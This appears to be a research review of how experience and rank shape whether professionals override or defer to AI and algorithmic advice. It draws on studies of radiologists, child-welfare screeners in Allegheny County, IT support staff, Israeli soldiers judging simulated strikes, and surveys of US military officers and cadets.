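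*Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Large Language Model in CT Protocol Assignment* found no advantage for seniority. A language model recommended settings for CT scans. Across 800 decisions by each group, radiologists correctly overruled a wrong recommendation in 36 cases and residents in 39. Long practice may matter less for choosing a protocol than for reading an image.

Language models also give reasons and sources, which can persuade experienced doctors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years in medicine. When GPT-4 gave a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, about 30% of the radiologists' answers matched it. When it listed five possible diagnoses and the top one was wrong, 63% to 80% matched the top one. The comparison is imperfect because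 GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without it. The radiologists were most accurate overall when given step-by-step reasoning, and the formats had broadly similar effects on those with more and less than 12 years in the field.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians, 20 of whom had at least ten years of practice after residency, answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. This figure was 92% among physicians who thought none of the sources supported the model, but 34.8% among those who thought at least one did.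 The physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

Chanda and colleagues used natural errors and collected a first answer to every question, so their design could show whether experienced doctors are better at rejecting wrong advice when they start out right. But the 46 physicians received wrong advice after a correct first answer only 48 times, or about once each. A reliable comparison by experience would need many more questions on which the model was wrong.

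## Overrides in daily work: a child-abuse hotline and other field studies

The experiments with radiologists mostly relied on planted errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault similarly gave the staff of a child-abuse hotline wrong risk scores while they were making decisions about real families. Staff often overrode scores that were too low, but the most experienced did so no more reliably than recent recruits. Experience seemed to matter more in a company's test of an aid for IT support, where mid-career workers gained most.

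### Who may override the score

Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. After a call screener enters the details of a report about a child, the tool shows a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20, based on county records such as the family's earlier contact with child welfare, the courts and mental health services. One model predicts whether someone will report the child again, and another predicts whether the child will be placed outside the home. The screener sees the highest score from either model for any child in the report, and then recommends closing the case or investigating it.

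The right to override depends on rank. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the software flags the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and only a supervisor can approve closing it. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes investigation as the default for these cases, not an obligation, despite the "mandatory" label. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed the default in 61% of flagged cases and overrode it in the other 39%.

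That figure does not show who first suggested the overrides. A screener may have persuaded the supervisor to close a case, and other screeners may have wanted to close cases but never asked. If the county counted overrides of flagged cases by rank, it would credit them all to supervisors, because only supervisors have the authority to make them. Senior staff can therefore have a higher override rate because of the rules, even if they and junior staff think equally well of the software.

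### When the displayed scores were wrong

Until February 2019, a fault caused the software to read some entries in families' records as zero, so some displayed scores differed from what the models would have produced with the correct data. Most of these errors were small, and the displayed score was usually too low. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records themselves.

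*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with corrected ones. The researchers first checked that staff used the tool at all. After the tool was introduced, the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, but the rate for cases that the corrected scores would have flagged rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff also seemed to notice when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose scores were too low and around 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because the county later offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same range.

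De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff could recognise and override mistaken scores. But a screener who ignored the score and relied on the call and the correct records would have produced much the same pattern. Nobody recorded what screeners thought before they saw the score, so it is unclear from the data whether they were correcting the software or paying little attention to it.

The rise from 58% to 71% suggests that staff paid some attention to the tool. Yet they investigated these high-risk cases about equally often whatever score the screen displayed, even when that score was far too low. In a follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) suggest that the tool's arrival may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in general.

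The evidence on mistaken flags is less reassuring. Staff investigated 57% of wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues took this as a sign that staff resisted errors even when closing a case required a supervisor's approval. The follow-up compared wrongly flagged cases with similar cases that had correct scores and no flag, and estimated that a mistaken flag multiplied the odds of investigation by about 2.4. These results can both be true if a mistaken flag made an investigation more likely, but less so than a correct one.

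But the follow-up had only 41 wrongly flagged cases, and its estimate (p = 0.02) was not significant at the researchers' own threshold of 0.01. If the effect is real, screeners may have been reluctant to ask for approval, supervisors may have refused it, or the word "mandatory" may have influenced both.

### Senior, junior and temporary screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff had coped with the fault because many had learned the job without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with 28,736 decisions by 76 screeners. They classed screeners as senior if they had handled at least 300 cases both before and after the tool arrived, as junior if they had started afterwards and handled at least 300, and otherwise as temporary. All three groups worked as call screeners, so "senior" refers to experience, not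 rank.

The table shows, in percentage points, how the investigation rate changed with the displayed score and how much higher the rate was when that score was too low. The figures adjust for case details, month and supervisor. The last column covers only cases without a flag.

| Screeners | Number | Change per point of displayed score | Change when the score was too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 11 | +0.8 | +13.8 |
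| Junior | 16 | +1.1 | +14.8 |
| Temporary | 49 | +0.7 | +14.0 |

Junior screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely than senior screeners' did. Seniors also investigated a larger share of cases overall. Cheng and Chouldechova's coefficients imply that this gap was about 10 percentage points at a score of 1 and 4 points at a score of 20. Seniors therefore differed mainly in investigating more of the families that the software rated as low risk, and they were no more likely than juniors to dismiss a high score.

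Experience does not fully explain this pattern, because temporary screeners followed the score no more closely than seniors did. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that temporary staff may have used the tool too rarely to rely on it. The seniors had also learned the job before the tool existed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of long service from that of having worked without a score.

When scores were too low, the three groups responded almost identically (p = 0.91 for the difference). Coping with the tool's errors therefore did not seem to require experience of working without it.

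Experience might still help a screener influence the supervisor, who has the right to override. When a flagged case had a score that was too high, staff were about 5 percentage points less likely to investigate if a senior screener had handled it, with no such drop for junior or temporary screeners. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that senior screeners may have been better at giving supervisors reasons to close the case. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the study did not compare supervisors of different ranks.

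### IT workers with different amounts of experience

*Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (Allen and Choudhury, 2022) analyses an experiment that a large Indian technology company ran on its own IT support staff. These workers resolve "tickets", requests for help with problems such as forgotten passwords and security faults. They often have to find the right set of instructions among more than 7,000. The company had built an aid that reads a ticket and lists the instructions most likely to apply. The worker chooses a set, checks details such as the server address, and lets the software carry it out.

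About 150 volunteers each received eight tickets, normally four to resolve by hand and four nearly identical ones to resolve with the aid. The aid's first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, and its list always included the right instructions, but the participants knew neither fact. Allen and Choudhury measured domain experience as total years of IT work and compared each person's success with and without the aid.

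On average, the aid made no clear difference to how many tickets workers resolved. Only workers with moderate experience resolved significantly more with it. Those with three years or less resolved fewer, and those with ten years or more resolved about as many with or without it. This inverted-U pattern also held in the two-lines test, so it does not depend on fitting a quadratic curve.

Allen and Choudhury explain the curve by two effects of experience. It improves people's ability to judge and apply the aid's advice, but also makes them more averse to accepting it. If *A* is the benefit from ability after *x* years and *R* is the loss from rejecting good advice, then:

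$$\text{gain from the aid}(x) = A(x) - R(x)$$

Workers gain more from the aid as they become more experienced, as long as their improving ability to judge its advice outweighs their aversion to using it. Allen and Choudhury argue that people learn quickly at first and then more slowly, while aversion is strongest among experts. At some point, another year of experience therefore reduces the gain. The most experienced workers can be the best judges of the aid's advice and still gain less from it than workers with moderate experience.

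The workers' behaviour gives this explanation some support. Both the least and the most experienced often handed tickets back without choosing any instructions. The tickets that novices handed back took their colleagues about nine minutes longer to resolve than the ones novices attempted, which suggests that novices gave up on hard problems. Veterans handed back tickets that were no harder than the ones they kept. Among attempted tickets, success with the aid rose steadily with experience, but this comparison is weaker than the main experiment because workers chose which tickets to attempt.

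In interviews, veterans said they understood how the company's systems were connected and worried about what a wrong command might do. One said they "cannot blindly run" the instructions. Their caution may be reasonable. The experiment counted a returned ticket as a failure, but in normal work someone would resolve it by hand later, so the result would be a delay. Because the right instructions were always on the list, rejecting the whole list was never the right choice in the experiment. In daily work, a veteran who refuses to run a doubtful command might prevent a server from failing.

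Position could also explain some of the veterans' caution. The company divides its support staff into three levels, which closely follow years of experience, and gives higher levels tickets that are harder or need more permissions. The curve also appeared within the middle level alone, so differences between levels cannot explain all of it. But everyone in the experiment with more than ten years of experience was at the top level, so for them the effects of experience and position cannot be separated.

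### Why this is not the AI-familiarity curve

Horowitz and Kahn also proposed an inverted-U relationship, but theirs is between exposure to AI and deference to it.

| | Horowitz and Kahn | Allen and Choudhury |
|---|---|---|
| What increases from left to right | Exposure to AI | Years of IT work |
| What the height of the curve measures | How often people switch after AI advice | How many more tickets people resolve with the aid than without it |
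| People in the middle | Defer most, whether the advice is right or wrong | Gain most from the aid |
| Proposed reason for the fall | People learn the limits of AI | People reject good advice |

A technician with 15 years of experience who has never used AI is at the far right of the curve for job experience and the far left of the curve for AI experience. So knowing that someone is "experienced" is little help in predicting how they will treat an aid, unless we also know what they have experience with.

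### Screening teams in other field studies

The Allegheny data cannot show what staff would have done without a score during the same period. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) offers a better comparison from a large county in the western United States, where, for technical reasons, screening teams could see a risk score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. The paper compares how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the score was introduced, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023.

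The score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk cases and to use a less intrusive kind of assessment for some of the cases they did take up. It had no such effect on higher-risk cases, and its influence faded over time. Because each team consisted of a supervisor or administrator and up to three caseworkers, the team's decision alone cannot show whether a caseworker who accepted a low score was following the software or the supervisor.

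Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and had too little information about the family's circumstances. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, but Wildeman found no principled resistance to the tool. The results describe staff as a whole, so they don't show whether long-serving caseworkers discount the scores more than new ones do.

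### What override logs cannot show

Logs of real decisions avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment, but staff do not all receive the same cases, so their decisions are hard to compare. Allegheny supervisors told Cheng and Chouldechova that they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced screeners. The average displayed score was nearly the same for senior screeners (13.3) and junior screeners (13.0), but the score may not capture what made a case complex.

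Suppose a senior and a junior screener both investigate a low-scoring case whenever the caller describes something serious. A supervisor gives each of them 100 low-scoring cases. Thirty of the senior's calls are serious, compared with 20 of the junior's. The senior will override the score 10 percentage points more often, about the gap that Cheng and Chouldechova's coefficients imply at the lowest scores, even though both screeners treat the software identically. Assigning cases at random would solve this problem.

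Logs also do not show whether an override was right. The software predicts what will happen to a child, while the screener has to decide whether the current allegation justifies an investigation. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a similar tool that does not use the current allegation. A child with no history of child-welfare involvement might receive a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history might receive a high score when the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Staff are right to override the score in both cases.

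For the same reason, closer agreement with the software is not necessarily an improvement. After Allegheny County introduced a new version of its tool, staff investigated many more of the children the tool placed in the highest risk category. But the share of investigated children whose cases the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023). The evaluation notes that concurrent policy changes may explain at least part of the fall.

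The most serious gap is that investigators learn about a family only if someone investigates. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, about 9,400 of 23,600 cases were not investigated, so they had no outcome to analyse. When a screener overrides a low score, investigators can then find out whether the concern was justified, but when a supervisor overrides a high score and closes the case, the log usually contains nothing that could prove the decision wrong. A department that judged its staff by these records could identify unnecessary investigations much more easily than missed abuse.

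Researchers can reduce this problem by using outcomes that do not depend on the screening decision. Haim and Vaithianathan report that Grimon and Mills' randomised trial found fewer hospital-reported injuries among children when staff had access to a risk tool. Hospitals can record an injury whether or not anyone investigated the family, so this measure also covers the closed cases.

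## Israeli soldiers and a replica of a targeting system

Armies rarely publish records of the strikes they approve and reject, so Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of a military targeting aid and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on it (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026). Participants approved strikes less often when the intelligence came from an AI than when it came from human officers, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. The stakes of a decision may therefore affect how much people defer to AI, whoever they are. But the strikes had no known right answers, so the result does not show that soldiers trusted the AI too little.

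### The two experiments

Shereshevsky and Gross work at the University of Haifa, in law and political science, and Shandler works on cybersecurity at Georgia Tech. Their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (University of Haifa), says that soldiers might defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because of AI's limits and doubts about who is accountable for its errors.

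The researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of an AI targeting aid that armed forces already use. Participants then judged simulated strikes, which varied in the source of the intelligence (the AI or human analysts), the expected civilian harm, and the amount of supporting detail.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the AI and human sources. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. He argues that legal scholars often assume soldiers will approve an AI's targets without scrutiny, and that they overlook research in which people avoid relying on machines when the risks are high. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

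The abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, describes "strong evidence" of algorithm aversion, but the evidence could be strong even if the effect were small. Suppose that each experiment had about 1,000 participants, half of whom judged a strike recommended by the AI and half the same strike recommended by a human analyst. A difference of just over six percentage points between the two groups would be statistically significant, even though most soldiers would have made the same decision whatever the source.

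The effect of detail may also be less certain than the effect of the source. According to a reader who commented on Schneier's post, the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each strike. If the researchers varied the detail only between the two experiments, other differences between them, such as who took part, could have helped close the gap. It also matters whether the gap closed because soldiers approved more of the AI's strikes, fewer of the human analysts' strikes, or both.

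More detail does not always improve decisions. In the dermatology study, physicians who thought a language model's sources supported its wrong answer usually abandoned their own correct answer. In the Israeli experiments, more detail led soldiers to treat the two sources of advice alike, but the tasks had no right answers, so the results don't show whether the soldiers chose better targets.

### Rank, politics and technological literacy

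Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay reports results by rank, combat experience or military role, so they provide no evidence on whether a major is harder for an AI to persuade than a sergeant. Surveys of US officers address that question more directly.

The abstract states that trust in military AI varies with "individual predispositions". According to the reader on Schneier's blog, participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary, were male or held conservative political views tended to approve more strikes. Technological literacy was associated with how confident participants felt about their decisions.

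These attributes may have nothing to do with deference to AI. For example, conservative soldiers might approve 80% of strikes recommended by human analysts and 70% of those recommended by the AI, while liberal soldiers might approve 50% and 40%. Conservatives would approve more strikes overall, but both groups would approve ten percentage points fewer when the AI recommended them. Politics would moderate the effect of the source only if that gap differed between the groups. Similarly, a technologically literate soldier who feels certain may be certain that the AI is right or that it is wrong.

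### What a lower approval rate means

In the West Point study, cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. Every aircraft in that study was either friendly or hostile, and the researchers knew which. In a simulated strike, by contrast, the soldier has to judge whether the target is a militant, which is a question of fact, and also whether striking him is worth the harm to civilians, which is partly a question of values.

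Suppose soldiers approve 80 of 100 strikes when human analysts propose them and 70 of the same 100 when the AI does. If only 50 of the strikes are justified, the soldiers have approved at least 20 unjustified strikes proposed by the AI, so they trust it too much, even though they trust it less than they trust people. If 90 are justified, they have rejected at least 20 justified strikes and trust the AI too little.

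The comparison therefore shows a preference for human sources. It is evidence of algorithm aversion only if the AI deserved as much trust as the analysts. The comparison also cannot rule out automation bias, because soldiers might accept too much advice from both sources. The approval rates compare groups, so they do not show how many soldiers changed their minds because of the AI.

### How high stakes could widen the gap

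A soldier may reject the AI mainly in high-stakes cases even if he trusts it equally in all of them. Let *p* be the probability, in the soldier's judgement, that the target really is a militant. *B* is the value of striking a militant, *C* is the cost of killing someone whom the intelligence has misidentified, and *H* is the expected harm to bystanders, which occurs either way. On this simple account, the strike is worth approving if:

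$$pB > (1-p)C + H$$

Rearranging gives the minimum probability that the soldier should require:

$$p > \frac{C + H}{B + C}$$

The formula shows how the stakes affect the decision, although nobody can measure these quantities precisely and the law does not reduce the decision to a formula. If *B* is 10 and *C* is 20, the soldier needs a probability above 0.70 when *H* is 1, and above 0.83 when *H* is 5. Suppose he thinks that a human officer's identifications are right 90% of the time and the AI's 80%. He will approve strikes based on either's identifications when the harm to bystanders is low, but only those based on the officer's when it is high.

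This would produce the pattern that Shereshevsky and his colleagues found, even if soldiers had no special reluctance to let a machine decide matters of life and death. It would also explain the effect of detail, since a soldier has no reason to treat the AI's identification differently from the officer's if the supporting data convince him that it is as reliable.

Soldiers may also reject the AI's advice because they expect harsher criticism for civilian deaths if they relied on software. To separate this explanation from doubts about accuracy, researchers could ask participants how likely the target is to be a militant before asking whether to strike. If soldiers give the same probability whether the advice comes from the AI or an officer, but still approve fewer of the AI's strikes, doubts about accuracy cannot be the reason.

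Differences in stakes also complicate comparisons between ranks. In i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), an official of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describes thresholds that require higher levels of command to authorise certain strikes. If riskier strikes go to more senior officers, those officers may reject more AI recommendations just because their cases are harder. The same problem affects comparisons between screeners in Allegheny County.

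### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The soldiers' caution in the experiments seems to conflict with press reports about the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported on Lavender, an AI system that scored people in Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants. As Fortune (2024) summarised the officers' account, Lavender's list included as many as 37,000 people at one point, and intelligence staff knew that about one identification in ten was wrong, but officers spent only seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Fortune could not verify this.

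The best-known figure, 20 seconds per target, came from one source describing their own practice, according to the passage quoted in The Washington Times (2024). Since then, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* has attributed the figure to "intelligence officers", and *Black Box Warfare* has referred to "many operators". One officer's testimony is weak evidence of what was usual, although other sources also described hurried checks.

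The IDF disputed Abraham's report on the day it appeared. The Conversation quoted the IDF as saying that analysts must examine each target independently. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan argue that using Lavender is a very preliminary step, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then analyse the recommendations more carefully.

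The dispute revived in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary about Israeli targeting. The official who spoke to i24NEWS had not seen the full film, but argued that its interviewees worked only in the first of seven stages. In the official's account, an analyst gathers intelligence and a second intelligence officer verifies it. Other staff then plan the strike, lawyers review the plan, and an operational commander decides. Further checks follow before and after the strike. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* that the IDF also described Lavender as a database to help analysts, not a list of approved targets.

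These accounts overlap more than they first appear to. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that one of Abraham's own sources in 2024 said strikes still underwent a collateral damage check after a person had checked the target. The 20 seconds may therefore refer only to confirming the target's identity. Even if all seven stages took place, that first check could have been very short, and a description of the official procedure cannot show how carefully people followed it. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI helped make mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

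Soldiers may also approve targets quickly for reasons other than automation bias. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that hurried reviews probably resulted from a combination of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. The pressure is evident from the workload, since checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, while ten minutes each would take more than 6,000. A soldier who expresses scepticism about AI in an experimental survey might still approve its targets quickly if his unit expected hundreds of decisions a day.

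Orders could have had a similar effect. Two of Abraham's sources said they had permission to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant. The IDF denies that it ever automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. An article from Georgia Tech (2026) argues that lax rules of engagement probably explain civilian deaths in Gaza better than automation bias does. If so, an officer who approved a target in seconds may have been deferring to his commanders' policy more than to Lavender.

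An accuracy of 90% would also not justify following every identification Lavender makes, because killing the wrong person may be far worse than sparing a militant. Under the formula above, a 90% chance that the target is a militant justifies a strike with no bystanders only if the harm of killing the wrong person is less than nine times the benefit of striking a militant. The requirement is stricter when bystanders are at risk.

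### Trainee officers who ignored the labels

An Australian experiment tested lethal decisions that had right answers. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to protect a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled gun. Each trainee watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching the team. The trainees had orders to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. They fired by aiming a crosshair with a mouse and clicking.

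The stranger carried either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. Some clips had no labels. Others had correct or incorrect labels for what was on the screen, like those of object-recognition software. The researchers counted a decision as right if it followed the rules of engagement and the laws of war.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees chose correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on their own eyes, perhaps because the instructions warned that labels could be wrong.

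The trainees' own judgment was not always reliable. In the clearer version of the first set of clips, the researchers' coefficients imply that trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera, so they apparently shot at most of the people with cameras. A trustworthy label could have prevented many of those mistakes.

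But the labels in the experiment were wrong as often as they were right, so a trainee who ignored them all lost nothing on average. The experiment cannot show whether trainees would also have ignored software that was usually right.

The result is also too imprecise to rule out an effect. In the clearer version of the second set of clips, the coefficient for correct labels was 0.44, with a standard error of 0.39. The odds of a right decision with a correct label could therefore have been anywhere from about 30% lower than the average across the label conditions to more than three times that average. The labels only named objects, whereas the Israeli system recommended people to strike, so ignoring a label is not quite the same as overriding a recommendation.

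### Cadets with a robotic adviser

American cadets were much more willing to take a machine's advice on a moral question. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 cadets on a three-month military course worked with an assistant on tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. The researchers randomly assigned 41 to a humanoid robot and 21 to a person in the same role.

At the end, the cadets had to choose how many soldiers and civilians would die in an imaginary war. Five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After they chose, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths. They chose again, then received the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and made a final choice.

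After the first advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with the robot changed their answer (49%), as did 10 of the 21 with the human adviser (48%). The groups were small, so the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. The study had no group that reconsidered without advice. But almost all the changes were toward the adviser's recommendation, which would be unlikely if cadets had simply been unsure of their answers.

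The first advice often influenced cadets only briefly. Of the 30 who changed their answer after it, 28 changed it again after the second advice, and 16 returned to their original answer. The second advice was closer to most cadets' original views, so it may have given them a reason to return to an answer they had always preferred.

Several cadets in the robot group wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet the group as a whole changed its answers about as much as the group with a human adviser. A changed answer does not necessarily show deference, though, because a cadet could move one step towards the advice without adopting it.

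Unlike these cadets, the Israeli soldiers treated AI and human sources differently, though both groups faced choices about civilian deaths. The cadets' three months of working with the robot may have made it seem more like a colleague. The advice also differed, because the cadets' dilemma stated how many people would die under each option and the adviser added only an argument, not new facts. The Israeli soldiers had to rely on their source to identify the target, and the gap between AI and human sources disappeared when they received more of the underlying information. People may therefore care less about whether advice comes from a machine when they can judge the reasons for themselves, even if lives are at stake.

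## War-college officers and cadets: what surveys show about rank

Surveys of American officers and cadets offer better evidence than the Israeli experiments on whether trust in military AI depends on rank. The main survey found only limited differences between ranks, but most of its respondents were senior officers. In a follow-up, cadets said they trusted AI more than those officers did. Neither result shows who would override a wrong recommendation, because participants rated imaginary systems and received no advice to accept or reject.

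### Nine imaginary systems

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes the author's October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army War College, where he teaches, and the Naval War College. The services draw their future generals and admirals from these colleges' students. His earlier account, *Trust but verify* (2024), published on the website of the Modern War Institute at West Point, reports that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers.

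He used a conjoint survey, in which people rate descriptions that differ in several features at once and a computer sets each feature at random. One description might combine high accuracy with many civilian deaths, and the next low accuracy with few. Over hundreds of descriptions the other features even out, so he can estimate the effect of accuracy by comparing the average ratings of accurate and inaccurate systems.

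Lushenko asked the officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against a peer adversary. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The versions varied in platform (ground, air or space), purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian casualties, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology.

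Systems with maximum precision had an average rating of 0.70. Those with moderate precision, the lowest level in the survey, averaged 0.59. The effect of precision is the difference:

$$0.70 - 0.59 = 0.11$$

That is a little under half a point on the original five-point scale. The table shows this effect beside the other main ones.

| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | Highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
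| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Purpose | Collecting intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |

The platform and the other country made no clear difference. Although Lushenko emphasises international regulation, officers trusted systems under US regulation (0.66) almost as much as those under international regulation (0.67).

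Civilian casualties changed trust nearly three times as much as precision did. Lushenko takes trust to mean a willingness to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. By that definition the result is odd, because a weapon can perform exactly as expected and still kill many civilians. The officers seem to have rated both how well a system would work and whether they approved of the results. One officer wrote that they would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers, which is a judgement about how to weigh lives.

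The survey is also less relevant to AI advice than the article's title suggests. The officers read about a technology that Army forces use in a war, with no adviser or recommendation involved. Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, such as those in an escalating crisis, but in 2024 he presented it as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield. He argues that the officers' attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and suggests that researchers who disagree could add scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

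### Majors, colonels and missing lieutenants

Lushenko writes that trust differed between ranks only "to a limited degree", and suggests that senior officers share a strong professional culture. In discussing his results, he does not say which ranks he compared, how many officers held each rank, or how much their trust differed.

The survey included fewer than 100 officers, so a small difference between ranks could easily be due to chance, and a large one could go undetected. Each officer gave nine ratings, for a total of more than 800. The repeated ratings help to measure the effect of precision, because the same officer saw both precise and imprecise systems. They help much less with rank, because each officer's rank stays the same, and extra ratings from one major add little information about majors in general.

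In Lushenko's survey, officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI gave ratings 0.14 higher than those who did not. This gap is larger than the effect of precision, but it was significant only at the 10% level, while the effect of precision was significant at the 0.1% level. A gap of 0.14 between majors and colonels might be just as hard to distinguish from chance.

The narrow range of ranks is a bigger problem. The sample was mainly majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, and their naval equivalents, and most were between 36 and 55 years old. If trust in AI fell steeply during an officer's first ten years, as lieutenants saw equipment fail in the field, and then stabilized, a survey of majors and colonels would find no difference between ranks, even though lieutenants trusted AI far more.

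War-college officers have also been through several rounds of selection, since the services promoted them and chose them for further study while many of the lieutenants who started with them left. If officers with certain attitudes to technology are more likely to stay and be promoted, senior officers will have similar attitudes even if military culture changed no one's mind. To separate the effects of selection from those of culture, researchers would have to survey lieutenants and keep surveying them over time, including those who leave.

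The officers answered without a superior watching and faced no sanction for an unwelcome answer, so the survey removed the authority and risk that go with rank. Majors and colonels could privately hold the same opinion of an AI aid and still treat its advice differently when they work together.

### Cadets and the digital-native assumption

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students to become officers. He reported for the Modern War Institute that the cadets trusted AI more than the war-college officers did. The cadets were also more willing to work with systems that misidentify more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. They may have accepted that the systems would make mistakes and thought the military benefit worth it. Lushenko does not attribute their trust to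 misplaced optimism.

Being willing to use a less accurate aid doesn't mean deferring to it. A cadet who agrees to use an aid that is wrong 30% of the time should override it more often than an officer who accepts only aids that are wrong 5% of the time.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of rank, since cadets are much younger than colonels and grew up with different technology. Lushenko describes the gap as generational, which would mean that today's cadets will still trust AI more than today's colonels do when they reach that rank. But military experience may instead make people sceptical, in which case the cadets' trust will fall as their careers progress. The two surveys were taken a month apart, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

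*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, addresses the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. When the two discussed the research in an Army War College podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko said that training could bring cadets to trust and support "minotaur warfare", in which AI directs soldiers on the battlefield, about as much as they already trusted AI for strategic decisions. This suggests that cadets' trust depended on what the AI was for, even though they had grown up with computers.

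Sparrow warned senior commanders against assuming that younger people share their attitudes. He also cautioned against simply deferring to them on technology, since people who grow up with a technology may be less critical of it than they should be.

### Enlisted soldiers and officers in other countries

In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected data from 114 US enlisted soldiers and officers, mostly infantry, at six events that included a tabletop war game, a virtual exercise and live firing. The soldiers considered or used armed drones and four-legged robots. At some events they rated their trust before training, after training and after using the equipment. In one live-fire test, three groups used drones that performed with varying success until all three drones broke.

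Mezzacappa and colleagues do not report trust by rank, although their design could show how trust changes when a platoon leader and a private see the same machine fail. They also acknowledge that their questionnaire may not measure trust clearly. Soldiers had to compare an AI with a "battle buddy" in many of the questions. When the researchers analysed which answers went together, they found separate groups of questions on whether the device followed the plan, whether it was dangerous and how it compared with a soldier. Some questions about trust formed a fourth group, with results opposite to what the researchers expected.

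In *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues surveyed more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, on the features and limits that engineers should build into autonomous weapons. These design preferences may have little to do with whether a soldier would reject an AI's recommendation.

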